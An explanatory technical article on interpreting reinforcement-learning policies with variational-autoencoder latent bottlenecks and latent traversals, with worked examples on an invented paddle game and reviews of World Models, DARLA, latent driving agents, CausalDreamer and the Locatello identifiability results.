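# Reading reinforcement-learning policies through latent bottlenecks and latent traversals

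## What a latent bottleneck and a latent traversal are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, such as a frame of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and takes an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and in the work described here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. It usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1.

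Such a policy is hard to read when the observations are images. Even a small frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, none of which alone represents anything a person would name. The ball in a paddle game, for example, is a few bright pixels, and they are different pixels in every frame. The network turns each frame into an action through layers of learned features, and training on reward alone does not push those features to correspond to balls or paddles. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe the practical risk in *Towards Governing Agent's Efficacy*. A designer can penalise only the bad outcomes she foresees, so an agent that maximises reward may cause harm she did not foresee, and an inspector would get little warning from the network's inner features.

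A latent bottleneck is a narrow layer that the designer puts between the observation and the rest of the policy. All information from the observation must pass through this layer as a short vector of numbers, called the latent code. Each number is a latent dimension. If the code has only ten numbers, for example, a person can do a latent traversal, which means varying them one at a time to see what each represents and how the agent uses it. Whether a person can interpret the numbers depends on how the designer trains the layer, and the usual starting point is a model with no agent.

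### Encoder, decoder and code

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an observation x and outputs a probability distribution over the codes z from which x could have come. The decoder goes the other way: it takes a code and outputs a distribution over observations. In the common Gaussian version the encoder produces two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is a random draw,

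z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh standard-normal noise. Because the noise enters from outside the network, the training algorithm can differentiate through the draw.

The posterior is the encoder's distribution over codes for one observation. The prior is the distribution the designer assumes for codes in general, typically an independent standard normal for each dimension. Averaging the posteriors over the dataset gives the aggregate posterior, which may differ from the prior. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) used an encoder with four convolutional and two fully connected layers to reduce pictures of simple shapes to ten latent dimensions.

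### The training objective

For each observation, training maximises

L(x) = E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's posterior, p(z) the prior and p(x | z) the decoder's distribution. The expectation runs over codes drawn from the posterior. This first term rewards faithful reconstruction: draw a code, decode it, and ask how probable the decoder makes the original observation. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. It is the penalty for departing from the prior.

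Kingma and Welling show that ln p(x), the log-probability of the observation under the whole model, exceeds the sum L(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder's posterior and the true one. A divergence cannot be negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on ln p(x), and raising L(x) either makes the data more probable or brings the encoder's posterior closer to the true one.

The two terms oppose each other. Reconstruction improves when each observation has a narrow posterior separate from the others, but the penalty shrinks when the posteriors spread out over the prior and overlap. Where they overlap, the decoder may confuse one observation with another. Burgess and colleagues argue that the best arrangement under this trade-off puts similar observations next to each other, because confusing neighbours then adds little reconstruction error. That would explain why small steps in the code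 so often produce small changes in the picture.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one symbol:

L(x) = E[ln p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), with β greater than 1.

The β-VAE objective comes from a constrained problem, which is to make reconstruction as good as possible while keeping the divergence below some limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. The hypothesis was that a stronger pull towards a prior with independent dimensions would yield a disentangled code, in which each dimension tracks only one factor of variation. A factor of variation is a property of the scene that changes between observations, such as an object's position. The right value of β varies widely, and the experiments used 250 for photographs of celebrities, 20 for rendered faces and 5 for chairs. A higher β also tends to make reconstructions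 lose fine detail.

Burgess and colleagues used pictures of white shapes on a black background to test which details a model encodes first when capacity is limited. They gave the model the true factors of each picture, limited how much information about them it could pass on, and raised the limit during training. At 3.1 nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The factors appeared in order of how much they improved pixel accuracy. The objective doesn't include reward, so the model gives no special priority to a detail that decides the game but covers few pixels.

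### What one dimension costs

With a Gaussian posterior and a standard-normal prior the penalty splits into a sum over dimensions. For a single one it is

0.5(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the encoder assigns μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 to a dimension for some observation, the penalty is 0.5(0 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.605), or about 1.81 nats. If the dimension is noisier, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty falls to 0.5(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. In a β-VAE with β = 4, the penalty for the more precise dimension would be about 7.23 nats, and the dimension would have to improve the reconstruction by at least that much to justify its precision.

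The penalty is only an upper bound on the information a dimension carries. An encoder that gave μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 for every observation would incur a penalty of 1.81 nats but transmit nothing, because the posterior would always be the same. A dimension carries information when its mean varies with the observation. If the means have variance 0.99 across the dataset, adding the noise variance of 0.01 gives the aggregate posterior a variance of 1, matching the prior. The average penalty is then 0.5(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.605), about 2.30 nats, which is −ln 0.1. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) gives the same expression, −ln σ, for the information a dimension carries in this matched case.

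A dimension incurs no penalty when its posterior equals the prior for every observation. It then carries no information, which is called posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines collapse for a whole code and also requires the model's true posterior to equal the prior. Exact equality is a strict test for a trained network, and *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) compares definitions ranging from exact equality to versions that allow small departures, or exceptions on a small part of the data. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) give a workable rule in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. They average each dimension's penalty over the data, then count the dimension as collapsed if the average is vanishingly small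 and as informative if it exceeds a threshold. They warn that an informative dimension is not necessarily meaningful.

Demisse explains why dimensions collapse by starting from the slope of the penalty, which pushes σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ. This force is 9.9 at σ = 0.1 and zero at σ = 1. Only better reconstruction counteracts it, so if a dimension doesn't improve reconstruction, its σ drifts to 1 and stays there. A ten-dimensional code has eight more dimensions than it needs for a game with two things to track, so collapse is not necessarily a fault.

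Many trained VAEs are divided this way. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes a regime of active dimensions, with σ² far below 1, and passive ones, with μ² near 0 and σ² near 1, which don't affect the decoder's output. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) adds mixed dimensions, which are active for some observations and passive for others. A dimension for a bonus object that appears in one frame out of fifty would be mixed, and an inspector who started from one of the other forty-nine could easily mistake it for a passive one.

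### The traversal as a procedure

A traversal takes four steps.

1. Encode one observation and take the posterior means as its code. This starting code is the anchor.
2. Pick one latent dimension and give it a series of values, while every other dimension keeps its anchor value.
3. Decode each of the resulting codes into a picture.
4. Lay the pictures side by side and name what changes.

Burgess and colleagues run the chosen dimension from −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of a standard normal, though a fixed range can miss values that the encoder produces. In a variation on this method, Lang and colleagues hold the other dimensions at values sampled from the posterior and measure how much each output feature varies along the traversal. This measurement also works for tabular data, where there are no images to inspect.

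An experiment by Burgess and colleagues shows how much the fourth step depends on training. They trained two models on pictures of a single blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four dimensions, and in places a small step made the spot jump or left two spots in the picture. The model with β = 150 used two dimensions, and small steps moved the spot by small amounts. Photographs are harder. In the celebrity faces used by Higgins and colleagues, the ordinary VAE's traversal of head angle also changed the person's emotion, glasses and gender, and no short name describes that combination. A good fit to the data doesn't guarantee one meaning per dimension, since a code that mixes the factors can fit equally well.

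### A paddle game

An invented game makes the procedure concrete. A ball falls towards the bottom of the screen, where the agent slides a paddle left or right to meet it. Assume that training has gone perfectly. The code has two latent dimensions: b is the ball's horizontal position and p the paddle's. Both are zero at the centre of the screen and positive to the right, and across frames they are independent standard-normal variables. The policy is

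action = tanh(3(b − p)).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. An action of −1 moves the paddle left at full speed, 1 moves it right at full speed, and 0 keeps it still. The policy moves the paddle towards the ball.

The anchor is a frame with both objects in the centre, so b = 0 and p = 0. A traversal of b in steps of one half gives this:

| b | Decoded picture (paddle in the centre throughout) | Action |
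|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | ball far to the left | −1.000 |
| −1.0 | ball to the left | −0.995 |
| −0.5 | ball slightly to the left | −0.905 |
| 0 | ball in the centre | 0 |
| 0.5 | ball slightly to the right | 0.905 |
| 1.0 | ball to the right | 0.995 |
| 1.5 | ball far to the right | 1.000 |

Strictly, only the pictures are the traversal. The actions come from an extra step, in which the inspector feeds the same altered codes to the policy; the change in action is the policy response. The ball shifts by the same distance from row to row, but nine tenths of the change in action falls between b = −0.5 and b = 0.5. Real agents are more complicated. For example, the decoder in Yang and colleagues' Breakout player predicts the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one.

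### Three questions about the same dimension

People use traversals to try to learn what a dimension encodes, whether the policy uses it, and what the agent would do if the world changed in that way. These are separate questions, and a row of pictures partly answers the first but not the other two.

Even there, the pictures show only what the decoder draws when b changes, not what makes the encoder change b. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, point out that a dimension can correlate with a factor of variation across a dataset but have no effect on that factor when the decoder generates a picture. They treat each change to a dimension as an intervention, decode the altered code, and encode the resulting picture again. If the re-encoded value does not respond, the encoder could not detect the change in the picture.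 For the paddle game, an inspector would also want to move the ball in the frame itself and confirm that b follows.

The action column shows whether the policy uses the dimension. If we replace the policy with action = tanh(−3p), which brings the paddle back to the centre and does not depend on the ball, the traversal of b yields the same seven pictures because the encoder and decoder have not changed. The action, however, is now 0 in every row. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell the two agents apart, and would be wrong to conclude from a clear ball dimension that the agent follows the ball.

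Predicting what the agent would do if the ball really were further to the right requires more information than the table gives. A real change in the ball's position reaches the policy through the encoder, which may alter other dimensions along with b. The action would also change over time, while the table covers only a single frame. When b = 1, the original policy would start moving the paddle right at 0.995 of full speed, and the action would fall towards zero as the paddle closed the gap.

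The game is defined with ball and paddle independent, but in recordings of the ball-following policy the paddle would usually be near the ball. Frames with the two at opposite edges would be rare, so an encoder and decoder trained on those recordings would have been trained on few examples of them. A traversal of b from an anchor with the paddle at the far left would still produce codes for such frames, and the policy would return an action for each.

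## Placing a generative model between the observation and the policy

In the paddle game, the code was already given. For a real agent, the designer has to train the encoder, either before the policy exists, alongside it or afterwards. This choice affects what the code contains. Networks learn from gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce a loss. If the gradient of the policy's loss reaches the encoder, reward influences the code. Otherwise, the code depends only on what the decoder needs. Designs also differ in whether the policy receives a noisy sample from the posterior, its mean, or its mean and standard deviation together.

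### Freezing the encoder before the policy learns

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a driving agent in stages. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving on a simulated racetrack and trained a VAE to compress each frame into 32 numbers. Next they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector h from one time step to the next, to predict the coming code from the current code and action. The policy came last:

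action = W[z, h] + b.

Here [z, h] is the code z concatenated with the memory h. W and b together have 867 parameters, while the VAE has more than four million. An evolutionary search tuned W and b to maximize reward and left the VAE unchanged.

A linear policy is unusually easy to inspect. If h stays fixed, raising one latent dimension by 1 changes the action by the same amount from every anchor, given by a column of W. But the memory complicates inspection because it carries information from earlier frames, which a change to the current code does not affect. The policy has 867 parameters and three action outputs, which implies 256 memory inputs in addition to the 32 from the code. Without the memory inputs, the agent's driving was wobbly and unstable. According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, the full agent was the first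 known to solve the task, which requires an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials.

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) freezes the encoder to keep reward from shaping the code. In the paper's example, an agent should pick up oranges and avoid apples, in a world where oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red ones. An encoder that learns from reward may merge fruit and room into one feature, because the merged feature is enough to score well. If the rooms then swap colours, the policy fails. If the encoder has already learned fruit and room as separate dimensions, the policy can ignore the room. DARLA therefore trains a β-VAE on frames collected by a random policy, freezes it, and trains the agent's policy on its codes with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It then tests the agent in an altered environment without further training.

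Freezing the encoder also helps an inspector, because each dimension keeps its meaning while the policy changes, so one set of decoded pictures serves every policy trained on the same encoder. The weak point is the early data, in which the factors must vary enough, and in enough combinations, for DARLA's encoder to separate them. A random player of Breakout, for example, would seldom produce a frame with most of the bricks gone.

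The driving agent in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) used a frozen VAE with 16 latent dimensions and gave its policy the posterior mean instead of a sample. Removing the sampling noise improved the results. But the noise limits how much information a dimension can carry, so removing it also removed a safeguard for anyone interpreting the latent code.

For example, suppose a dimension has mean 0.05 when the ball is on the right and −0.05 when it is on the left, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.05², or 0.00125 nats, so any practical threshold would class the dimension as collapsed. The decoder receives a sample whose noise is much larger than the difference between the means, so it learns nothing useful from the dimension, and a traversal shows no ball. A policy that receives the mean can multiply it by 40 and apply tanh, which gives an action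 of 0.96 or −0.96. The agent would then be steering by a dimension that appears unused in the traversal images. Nothing in a frozen encoder's training favors encoding the ball this way, though it could happen by accident. When reward also trains the encoder, the policy's gradient can create such a channel.

### Training the encoder and the policy together

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a latent model of traffic jointly with a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The car receives a camera image and an image made from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, with the desired route drawn in. The latent code at each step summarises current and earlier inputs and actions. The policy chooses an action from this code, and its training objective includes a bonus for randomness in its actions,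 which encourages exploration.

The model decodes the same code into both a reconstruction of the sensor images and a semantic mask, which is a map of the scene from above in categories a person can recognise. Training needs the correct mask for every scene. After training, the model produces the mask from the code alone, and a person can compare it with the actual traffic.

The policy receives the latent code, not the mask. In a concept bottleneck, the named properties would be the policy's input, but here they are a second output decoded from the code. If a nearby car appears in the mask, the code contains information about it, but the policy may not respond to that information. If the car is missing from the mask, the code may lack the information, or the mask decoder may have failed to recover it. Changes along a traversal would be easier to name if they were decoded into masks rather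 than camera images, but the masks could only show changes that the labels cover.

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2024) describes a similar driving agent whose latent model learns alongside the policy and reconstructs the sensor images. It also includes a model that predicts the reward from the latent state, so reward prediction, as well as image reconstruction, can lead the latent state to encode details that affect reward.

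### Fitting a VAE afterwards

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) left the policy unchanged. They trained a β-VAE on frames from recordings of six trained agents playing Atari games, then grouped latent codes that were close in both value and time. They decoded the median code of each group to get a short series of typical frames, which they arranged as a map of how each agent played.

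The agents choose their actions without this VAE, so it is not a bottleneck, and changing one of its dimensions has no effect on any action. An inspector could decode the altered code and show the agent the resulting picture, but the agent's response would then also reflect any decoder errors. For instance, if the decoder blurred the ball while moving the paddle, the agent might react to the blur.

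### Adding the action to the code

Yang and colleagues let reward reach the encoder and built the agent's action into the decoder's input. The policy receives the encoder's mean μ and standard deviation σ for each of n latent dimensions, 2n numbers in all. It outputs an action vector a with m components, where m is smaller than n. For the decoder, the model draws a sample z from the posterior as usual, pads the action with zeros until it has length n, and adds the two. With the five latent dimensions and four action components of the Breakout model, the decoder receives

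(z₁ + a₁, z₂ + a₂, z₃ + a₃, z₄ + a₄, z₅)

and predicts the next frame. The first four dimensions are action-mapped and the fifth is unmapped.

The training objective is

L_total = L_policy + α · L_VAE,

where L_VAE is the β-VAE objective with the next frame in place of the current one. Its gradient updates the encoder, the policy and the decoder together. In the Breakout model α is 0.001 and β is 10, so the penalty for departing from the prior has a weight of only 0.01 beside the policy's objective. Yang and colleagues chose a small α so that the generative model would not disturb the policy's learning.

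The addition encourages the encoder to put what the agent controls into the action-mapped dimensions. If z₁ is the paddle's position and moving right adds to it, then z₁ + a₁ is the paddle's next position, and the decoder only has to draw the paddle there. Bricks and other things the agent does not directly control belong in z₅, because the action would shift their values if they were encoded in an action-mapped dimension.

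This arrangement also limits what a traversal can show. The decoder gives the same picture for z₁ = 0.4 with a₁ = 1 as for z₁ = 1.4 with a₁ = 0, because z₁ + a₁ = 1.4 in both cases. A picture of the paddle further right may therefore mean that the paddle was already there or that the agent moved it there. Yang and colleagues expect the picture to show the predicted result of the action the policy would choose after the change, but the objective does not require this. In the paddle game, raising p by 1 draws the paddle further right, while the policy tanh(3(b − p)) responds by moving it left.

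Yang and colleagues first tested the model without a trained policy, in an environment made from dSprites, a collection of simple two-dimensional shapes. Each picture contains a heart and a square. Random actions move, rotate or resize the heart, while the square changes position, size and angle at random. They scored the codes on disentanglement and on completeness, the degree to which a single dimension captures each factor, with a maximum of 1 for each score.

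| Model | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE without the action, β = 20 | 0.133 | 0.231 |
| VAE with the action, β = 1 | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| β-VAE with the action, β = 20 | 0.390 | 0.405 |

The best model is still far from encoding one factor per dimension. The comparison is also uneven, because the β-VAE without the action had to predict the heart's next position without access to the commanded direction, and its images were blurred. Some of the gain probably comes from giving the decoder the action in any form. A model whose decoder received the action as a separate input would have shown how much the addition itself contributes.

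In the Breakout traversals, the four action-mapped dimensions changed things the agent controls, such as the paddle's position. The fifth changed the bricks and the scoreboard together. It was the only unmapped dimension, so the model had little chance of encoding them separately. The Seaquest and Space Invaders models each had 20 dimensions, with 18 action-mapped for Seaquest and 6 for Space Invaders.

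Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and tabulated how much each value of the next state varied when they traversed each latent dimension. The standard deviations were larger for the action-mapped dimensions than for the others. That supports the intended split, but a dimension that moved the whole body at once would also produce large standard deviations. The results were harder to interpret visually than those for the games. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the actions being torques on every joint, so that moving one joint can affect the whole body.

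Yang and colleagues changed values in the mean vector while running Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, to see what each action-mapped dimension did. The dimensions corresponded to combined movements such as spreading or gathering the legs. By controlling the first two dimensions, they made the robot perform a back-flip without retraining it, although it had learned a different behaviour.

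The back-flip is good evidence that these dimensions influence the robot's actions, but weaker evidence of what they do when the robot runs normally. The traversals held all the other action-mapped dimensions at zero, whereas an ordinary traversal would keep them at the encoder's values. Zero may be a rare value for a leg in mid-stride, and several zeros together may be a combination that the policy never received in training.

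The range was also very wide, from −5 to 5. A standard normal draw falls outside it less than once in a million times. But the encoder's means need not follow the prior, particularly when α is small, so 5 might be less extreme for this robot than it looks. The paper does not report the range of means during ordinary running, which would show how extreme 5 is.

The traversals changed only the means. Yang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that σ mainly sets the scale of the noise, so changing μ is almost the same as changing z. This holds for the decoder, but σ is also half of the policy's input. An encoder could give two observations the same mean but different standard deviations, and the policy could respond differently to them, which traversing only the means would not show.

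### Separating control and reward

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) also reserves part of the code for what the agent controls, and it divides the code by relevance to reward as well. It starts with a large pretrained world model, a network that predicts future frames from past frames and actions. The model's frozen tokenizer, a video encoder and decoder, represents each frame with 4,096 numbers. Four more networks re-encode these into four groups of 1,024, one group for each combination of controllable or uncontrollable and reward-relevant or reward-irrelevant.

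Only the two controllable groups receive the previous action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. All four together must reconstruct the tokenizer's representation. The new code is as large as the old one, so it is not a narrow bottleneck, and traversing it one number at a time would not be useful. A planner, rather than a policy, uses this code to choose actions. It simulates batches of 256 action sequences, refines the best over four rounds, and chooses by predicted reward.

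Jha and colleagues normalised the scores so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. Each altered task changes one aspect of a familiar task and did not appear in training.

| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| – new background, catching a ball in a cup | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| – new background, turning an object with a finger | 0.087 | 0.316 |
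| – banana in place of a cube to push | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| – new maze layouts, mean of three | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training does not explain the gain on familiar tasks, because a control model with the same additional training but no grouping scored 0.167. The average for altered tasks obscures the fact that CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and the new object but worse on all three maze layouts. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments. The evaluation used 20 episodes per task and no significance tests.

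To measure where background information goes, Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes with two different backgrounds and compared the codes. In the two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups. When they split the tokenizer's original representation into equal parts, the corresponding shares were 44% and 46%. The grouping therefore moves background changes away from the part that predicts reward. However, the planner gets its reward predictions from all four groups, so a background change can still affect its choices. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. Those groups receive the action directly, so they could store it without representing anything it changed in the scene.

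### Small objects that matter for reward

A reconstruction loss weights an object by how much it changes the picture. Suppose the ball in the paddle game is a white square of 2 by 2 pixels on black, and that the decoder treats errors in each pixel as Gaussian with variance 1. Leaving out the ball adds half the squared error in each pixel to the loss, or 2 nats in all. Encoding its position with σ = 0.1 adds about 2.30 nats to the KL term when the codes match the prior, so the total loss is lower if the code leaves the ball out. Encoding a paddle of 12 by 2 pixels can reduce the reconstruction loss by up to 12 nats, so at the same precision it can still lower the total loss until β is about 5. The code would then give the agent an accurate position for its paddle but no information about the ball it has to catch.

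The assumed pixel variance matters as much as β here. With a variance of 0.1, leaving out the ball would increase the reconstruction loss by 20 nats, so the training objective of an ordinary VAE would favor encoding it.

In the shapes experiment of Burgess and colleagues, which had no agent, the reconstructions still lacked rotation at 15.4 nats. An agent whose reward depended on rotation could not have learned its task from that code.

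Higgins and colleagues ran into the problem in some of DARLA's tasks. They warn that raising β can remove crucial information, especially when that information occupies a small share of the pixels. They therefore compared images by features instead of pixels. They trained a second network to restore corrupted images, passed both the original image and the VAE's reconstruction through its early layers, and penalised the difference between the results. A small object's contribution to the loss then depends on how strongly it affects those features. The new objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and β becomes a weight that balances two goals.

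Predicting reward from the code is a more direct remedy, and CausalDreamer does this for two of its groups. Chen and colleagues' mask instead adds a loss on things that people chose to label, though a small object covers few pixels of a mask too. In Yang and colleagues' model, the policy's gradient can keep the ball in the code. The decoder still might not draw the ball, because a slight variation in the mean is enough for the policy but too faint for the decoder. The agent could then play well while its traversals showed no ball.

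### Effects on task performance

DARLA's main result is about transfer to altered environments, where Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 270.3% across a simulated robot arm, a set of three-dimensional game environments and several learning algorithms. The baselines include policies trained on codes that mix the factors, so the result is evidence about disentanglement as well as compression. It doesn't measure performance in the original environment, where a policy free to use every pixel might do better.

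Chen and colleagues report that their driving agent outperformed four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in crowded traffic. They credit the compact code with reducing the experience the policy needs. But the code also summarises past observations and is trained with labelled masks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. Yang and colleagues aimed to make a transparent policy and report no game scores or returns, so it is unknown how much their bottleneck reduces performance.

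The most direct evidence on β comes from robots whose VAE encodes movements instead of observations. *Data-Efficient Visuomotor Policy Training Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar et al., 2020) trains a robot arm to pick up objects from a table. The VAE compresses each movement from 553 numbers (seven joint velocities at 79 time steps) to two, three or six. The policy chooses a code, and the decoder turns it into a movement. A tight bottleneck therefore limits what the robot can do, rather than what it can react to, as a bottleneck on observations would.

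Across nine β-VAEs, β correlated negatively with policy performance (−0.791, p = 0.011). Performance depended most on how much of the range of training movements the VAE could reproduce, which correlated with reward at 0.969. The values of β were all far below 1, between 0.0032 and 0.016. They are not comparable with the 250 that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues used for faces, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues raised β until the divergence from the prior fell below 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, so the nine models represent only three levels of capacity.

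*Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison on two simulated tasks, hitting a hockey puck to a target and throwing a basketball. The reward in hockey is minus the final distance between puck and target, and in basketball it is minus the ball's closest horizontal distance from the basket as it passes the basket's height. Each cell gives the best rewards for codes with two, three and six dimensions.

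| β | Hockey | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.267, −0.266, −0.266 | −0.106, −0.109, −0.088 |
| 0.005 | −0.085, −0.060, −0.065 | −0.081, −0.119, −0.108 |
| 0.001 | −0.040, −0.033, −0.038 | −0.081, −0.093, −0.104 |

With the highest β, the puck finished about 27 centimetres from the target, and with the lowest, about 4 centimetres or less. Adding dimensions to the code did not help at the highest β, which suggests that the penalty was limiting the information in the code and that a larger code could not make up for it. In basketball, β made little difference.

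The hockey results are also evidence against the idea that raising β improves disentanglement but worsens performance. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues measured how much fixing one latent dimension narrowed the range of movements, and averaged this over the two most disentangled dimensions of each VAE. This average had a correlation of 0.979 with reward. The lowest β gave the best rewards, so the models with the weakest penalty tended to be more disentangled. One possible reason is that a code too constrained to hold both the direction and the distance of a shot cannot give each its own dimension. In basketball the same correlation was 0.131, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models.

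## Whether training gives each dimension a single meaning

In the paddle game, one dimension tracked the ball and the other the paddle only because the example assumed it. Training could just as well have produced this code:

u = (b + p)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2.

The new axes are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees, with one flipped. Up to scale, u is the average position of the two objects and v is the gap between them. Since b and p are independent standard normals, u and v are too, so the new code matches the prior as well as the old one did. A decoder that first computes b = (u + v)/√2 and p = (u − v)/√2 produces the same pictures as before, so there is no basis in the frames for preferring either code.

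The traversals, however, look different. From the centred anchor, raising u by 1 moves both the ball and the paddle 0.71 to the right, while raising v by 1 moves the ball 0.71 to the right and the paddle 0.71 to the left. An inspector who expected one object per dimension would call this code entangled, meaning that its dimensions mix the factors.

But the policy was action = tanh(3(b − p)), and b − p equals √2·v, so in the new code

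action = tanh(4.24v).

The action depends on v and not on u, so the inspector can read the whole policy from one traversal. With the original code, she would have to vary b from several paddle positions to notice that only the difference matters. The policy is therefore simpler to describe with the code that mixes the objects. Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on which factors one lists, and the agent may not act on the positions of the individual objects on the screen.

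### What observations alone cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the ambiguity affects any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density, not only normally distributed ones. Infinitely many one-to-one maps turn such a set into new variables with the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

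The proof constructs the maps. Suppose ball and paddle positions are uniform across the screen, so the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the square would change its outline and therefore the distribution. The proof instead replaces each position with its percentile, and each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal. It then rotates these normal values so that every new value mixes all the old ones, and reverses the first two steps. With the ball at the 75th percentile and the paddle at the 50th, the normal values are 0.674 and 0. A 45-degree rotation changes both to 0.477, which is the 68th percentile. The new pairs fill the same square uniformly, but moving the ball alone now changes both numbers.

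Any generative model built on the first variables therefore has a counterpart, built on the second, that produces exactly the same observations. An encoder that separates one set of variables mixes the other, and a learning algorithm cannot identify the right set from observations alone. Identifying it requires some assumption about the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues note that similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture, go back to 1999. They also stress that the theorem covers arbitrary generative models and does not rule out success on data with helpful structure.

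Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, with no agent involved. They compared the β-VAE with five related methods, training each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds per strength. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a good penalty strength because it had a better seed.

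One could train many encoders and keep the best, but scoring them requires the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the divergence from the prior, had no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and strength that had done best elsewhere. This choice did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials when only the dataset changed and in 54.9% when the score changed too, neither much better than a coin toss. The problem is milder for simulated agents, because the simulator can supply the true positions. But then the selection is no longer unsupervised, and it depends on which score is used. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

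Most of the methods try to make the dimensions of the sampled code independent, and they largely succeed. With one exception, however, the dimensions of the posterior mean generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. This matters for policies that receive the mean, such as Yang and colleagues' policy, because two dimensions can look independent in the decoder's samples but vary together in the policy's input.

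The study also weakens the case that disentanglement caused the transfer gains of DARLA, the agent with the frozen β-VAE. Locatello and colleagues list DARLA among the successful applications where disentanglement's role is unclear, and they did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably reduced the number of examples needed for a later task. That task was to classify the factors from the code, so the result does not directly contradict DARLA's gains.

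### Why β-VAEs often find readable axes

β-VAE traversals often show one recognisable change at a time, which is surprising given the theorem. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* attributes this to a computational shortcut called a diagonal posterior. The encoder outputs one standard deviation per dimension, so its noise is independent across dimensions. As a result, some rotations of the code give a lower training loss than others. If the encoder could also output correlations between the noise in different dimensions, rotating the code would not change the loss.

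The paddle game shows why. Suppose that moving the paddle by one unit changes the picture nine times as much as moving the ball by one unit, measured in squared pixel differences. If the code is (b, p), noise in it adds an error of

σ_b² + 9σ_p².

The penalty for departing from the prior roughly fixes the product s = σ_b·σ_p. The smallest error is then 6s, which occurs when the ball has three times as much noise as the paddle. In the code (u, v), each dimension moves both objects, so each has a weight of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the smallest error is 10s. The separated code has a smaller error because it can encode the paddle, which affects more of the picture, more precisely than the ball.

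The paper proves that, when the decoder is approximately linear around each code, the best arrangement makes different dimensions change the picture in orthogonal directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. A control experiment supports the explanation. On dSprites, β-VAEs had a mean disentanglement score of 0.33 out of 1, which is far from one factor per dimension. When the encoder could also output correlated noise, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise.

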